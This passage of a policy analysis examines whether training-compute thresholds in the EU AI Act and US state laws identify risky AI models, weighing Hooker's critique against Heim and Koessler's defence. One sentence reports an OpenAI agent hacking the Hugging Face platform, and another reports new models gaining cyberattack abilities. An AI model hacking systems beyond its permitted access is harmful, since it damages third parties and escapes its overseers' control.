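It is also not obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Institute for Law & AI's article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. That is a factor of 16 in three years, so a threshold that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 6 × 10²³ to keep covering models of the same ability. A model trained with as little compute as Llama-3 8B would then be above it. Heim and Koessler call this rate the upper limit on how fast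 a threshold might need to fall, because society may meanwhile adapt to a given level of ability. The threshold could even rise if experience showed that large models were safer than feared. They also criticise the Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for amendment without saying why it matters. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a given number of operations without making those operations more dangerous.

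Under Article 51(1)(b) of the Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact match those of models above it. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users and the kinds of input a model accepts. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. This route is a substantial answer to Hooker's argument that a count of operations would miss small but capable models and the systems built around them. But it works only if officials notice such a model, whereas a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will.

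A developer can also contest the label. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it present evidence that, "exceptionally", a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The label stands if the Commission finds the evidence insufficient. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. Hooker's imaginary model with good safety training might therefore struggle to avoid the label, since the training may limit the model's behaviour without removing its capabilities.

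The Act also counts more computation than Hooker's criticism of training compute might suggest. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the main training run. This narrows the gap she identified in distillation, because the wording seems to cover the compute a large model uses to write examples for a small one, though not the much larger amount used to train the large model. The total includes only work done before deployment, so Hooker's objection that it leaves out inference compute still fully applies.

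The Institute for Law & AI paper suggests that compute could matter even where no statute sets a threshold. That possibility matters more in the United States since President Trump revoked the order. A court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen a harm might consider how much compute went into the model, because scaling laws put developers on notice that larger models can do more. A company that had publicly promised stronger security for more capable models might owe a higher duty of care for those models. This is conjecture about how judges might reason, and a judge who accepted it would have to address Hooker's evidence that compute and ability are only loosely connected.

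### The same estimate, opposite conclusions

Both sides rely on the same estimate of how much a model can improve after its main training run. Hooker takes it from a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues and describes it as a gain of 5 to 20 times in performance. Heim describes it as equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, which is the more careful reading. With a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, 20 times the compute lowers prediction error by only about 14%, which is far less than a 20-fold gain in performance.

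Hooker takes the estimate to show that a threshold on training compute ignores much of what makes a model powerful. Heim replies that regulators can allow for a known range by building in a safety buffer. Suppose a government is worried about what a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do before any such improvement. If later techniques can be worth a factor of 20, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might reach the same level, so the government should set the threshold there. That threshold would have caught Llama-3 70B in 2024. At one point the Institute for Law & AI's article gives the range as 5 to 30 times, which would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and also catch Falcon 180B, Hooker's example of a large but weak model. A buffer can therefore account for later improvements, but it makes the filter less selective.

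Heim also argues that the existing thresholds already allow for gains from later training, because regulators looked at finished products such as GPT-4 when they judged which models deserved attention. That allowance covers the techniques known at the time. For future techniques, he relied on a forecast that they would not let a model "skip multiple generations" of scaling. Reasoning models, which use far more compute on each answer, began to test that forecast within months.

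He advised leaving the later stages out of the count and allowing for them when setting the threshold. Companies let customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and if each version had to be measured again, and perhaps tested again for safety, the paperwork would be enormous. He and Koessler thought this omission would lose little. In the language models of 2024, the later stages added perhaps 1% to the compute of the main run, and about 10% in the largest case they knew of, but the advice depends on that share staying small.

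The EU chose to count all compute and to use a separate test to limit the burden on companies that modify an existing model. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. An ordinary fine-tune that uses 1% of that compute falls far below the threshold.

### Who would pay for testing every model

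The most political argument for thresholds is that they spare small companies the cost of testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written a month after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, notes that critics of thresholds often want governments to measure dangerous abilities directly. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests, which large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Most of the thousands of tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. The essay proposes setting the threshold between the compute of GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. If the models above it turned out to be harmless, the government could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

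This argument is persuasive against anyone who would abolish thresholds and test everything. It is less persuasive against Hooker, who wanted to give extra scrutiny only to the top 5-10% of models. But a regulator would still need to score every model to find that top group, and developers can game the scores if they come from cheap benchmarks. A developer would also not know before training whether its model would face extra scrutiny, because that depends on what everyone else releases during the year.

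Transformer concedes that a model might become dangerous without crossing a threshold on training compute. It suggests also counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or adding a clause for any model as capable as those above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause would bring back the need to test small models, at least when there is some reason to suspect them.

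A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. A filter meant for a handful of rich companies would then catch dozens of models, and regulators would need many more staff to examine them. Heim and Koessler had considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the compute of the largest model to date. This is close to Hooker's remedy, except that it ranks models by compute alone, and a developer could work out where its model would rank before buying any chips.

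## Where the two sides part, and what has happened since 2024

Hooker and the supporters of thresholds agree that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not by itself decide what safety measures a developer must take. They disagree about how well it identifies the models worth examining. Much of the evidence on that question came after their exchange, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, a month after Heim and Koessler revised their paper.

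### Do dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models?

A compute threshold is most useful if dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most training compute. It then gives governments early warning, which lasts until models trained with less compute gain the same abilities.

The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders warning that the year's newest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, have acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both train at the largest scale, but they also lead in training methods and do not publish their compute totals, so the incidents cannot show how much of the danger came from compute.

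How long the warning lasts is even less certain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match an older one trained with 10²⁶ after about 27 months. But the 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, so the wait could be from seven months to six years.

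For some skills the gap has already been much shorter. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. OpenAI built both, so a government already watching the company because of o1 would have noticed o3-mini more easily than a similar model from an unfamiliar developer.

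Hooker restated her argument in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. It relies on the same pairs of models as the 2024 essay, and those pairs are still better evidence about size than about compute. Its claim that scaling laws reliably forecast only prediction error has better support. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time. They also found that minor changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

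The later essay expects progress to come from inference compute, from synthetic data that developers can tailor as needed, and from better interfaces between people and AI. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes Hooker's remark that "less reliable gains from compute" make computer scientists' work interesting again. Events have supported this forecast better than they have supported the essay's title. Reasoning models have made large gains from inference compute, but this also means using more compute. Developers had not given up on larger training runs either. Epoch AI put the growth of compute for pre-training, the main training run, at four to five times a year in 2025. *Is AI progress slowing down?* had already called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

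### What a count of training operations still captures

Reasoning training is a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, a company subject to such policies, compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's main training run.

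If OpenAI had used the same compute to extend the main run, the scores would barely have changed. With a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, 10% more compute lowers prediction error by only about half a percent. Epoch AI's other example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its main training run.

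On this evidence, Heim and Koessler were wrong to expect gradual change, because a single release broke the old relationship between training compute and test scores. Their advice to leave post-training out of the count is also outdated. It assumed that post-training added only about 1%, but by 2025 industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan put it at 10-20% of total training compute.

Epoch AI also reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training began with a tenth of the main run's compute, one tenfold increase would make the two equal. A second would make reasoning training ten times larger, and no company could pay for many more increases. Growth therefore has to slow to roughly the rate at which developers can add chips.

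That limit supports the case for thresholds. A new method adds little to a count of operations while it uses little compute, but once developers use a lot of compute on it, it raises any total that includes it, as the EU's does. The o1 case also weakens thresholds less than it first appears to, because if o1 did start from GPT-4o, any threshold low enough to cover GPT-4o would have covered o1 too. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear where developers use the most compute.

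But deciding what belongs in the compute total has become harder. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. For the language model phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget. Epoch AI found that existing rules did not count reward models, the separate networks that developers train to score answers during reinforcement learning.

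Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other awkward cases. A training run may fail and restart from a saved copy, and legislators would have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. If models start to learn continuously while people use them, all of that use might count as training. A model above the threshold might also help design a much more efficient architecture. Legislators would then have to decide whether the law covers a new model that uses this architecture but takes less compute to train than the threshold.

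The European Commission issued guidelines on counting computation in July 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must include all computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also favours a broad count. It argues that developers could hide substantial parts of their work if the rules ignored abandoned branches or covered only a single start-to-finish run.

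Outsiders can in principle check a compute total, as Heim and Koessler argued, but the EU still depends on what developers declare. Signatories of the open letter that Uuk summarises ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

None of these counting rules covers inference compute spent after release. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scores significantly higher with tools, without additional training. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

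Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, defend thresholds against this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on that report. They argue that when two models use equal inference compute, the one that took more compute to train will usually do better. That supports using training compute to rank models when inference compute is equal. But users can use very different amounts of inference compute for each answer, and a small model that uses a lot may outperform a larger one that uses less.

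### Ranking models, or regulating companies

If developers release 200 models in a year, Hooker's rule of examining the top 5-10% selects between 10 and 20, however dangerous the rest are. Regulators waste some effort if only three models are dangerous, and at least 20 dangerous models go unexamined if there are 40. Regulators would also have to measure all 200 to find the top group. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan, which is one person for every five or six of the 200 models, or almost two people per model if the unit examined only 20.

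Developers can also manipulate a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Hooker co-wrote, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Hooker had suggested ratings of this kind as one part of her index. The Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

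Some of that gain is luck, because the votes are noisy and even ten equally good versions will get slightly different scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of the ten will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The researchers confirmed the effect on the real Arena, where submitting several versions could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

Hooker's rule would make companies want a low place on a leaderboard instead of a high one. A developer could test ten versions in private and submit the one that scored worst. Regulators could demand every result, but they would then have even more to check.

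*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. By the end of 2028, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one, with 90% confidence. Heim and Koessler also considered a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. The number of new models above that threshold is forecast to stay roughly steady, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028 and a 90% range of 6 to 35.

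That is about as many as Hooker's rule would select from 200, and the regulator could find them from compute figures alone. The forecast relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some smaller ones. Under a relative threshold, if one company trained a model with more than ten times the compute of any other, every rival's new model would drop out of scope without becoming any safer.

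Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods.

Such a law could also address dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. It would cover a company's small models as well as its large ones, which would solve the o3-mini problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against making dangerous abilities the trigger, because developers would have a reason not to look for them.

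Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer because, they argue, the special problems of advanced models come from the models, while their creators vary considerably. The sample law also defines the relevant research partly by its aim of reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is much vaguer than a count of operations. And a company that built a dangerous model for less than $1 billion a year would not be covered, which is a version of Hooker's objection about small models.

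### The law since August 2024

California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would also have allowed the state to sue developers who failed to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Many of the bill's critics had objected to its reliance on training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, so the similarity to Hooker's argument is not evidence that she influenced the veto. Arnold and Bernardo criticise the bill's final draft for having no way to update the threshold apart from an adjustment for inflation.

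President Trump revoked the federal order in January 2025. Caputo (2025) warned soon afterwards that growing evidence of an end to the pre-training era had serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue.

State legislators kept the 10²⁶ threshold anyway. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use it, as does a bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives. SB 53 also considers company size, reserving its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and requires an annual reassessment. New York's act originally covered distilled models, which would have narrowed one of the gaps Hooker identified, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

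These laws will soon cover many more models. Maldonado writes that in February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶, and cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test will still limit how many developers face the strictest duties.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", which leaves developers without the advance notice that a published threshold would give. The executive branch is also considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer, according to Lawfare.

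The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also set a lower threshold, classing models as general-purpose if they were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand access to a model for testing, impose fines and order a developer to withdraw the model, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed some of its other rules, but the National Law Review notes that those for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

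The threshold for systemic risk has been harder to settle. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the systemic-risk label, although the Act already offers a limited way to do so.

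In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, although the Act can use such criteria to cover capable models below the threshold. By April it had not committed to a new figure, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, even though tens of models were expected to pass the existing one within months.

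The 10²⁵ threshold appears to have stayed the same through the year, since Uuk's account of the November meeting of the AI Board, where member states discuss the Act, mentions no change. The Commission could have amended the threshold without a new law, so the delay supports Hooker's case for one that adjusts according to a set rule.
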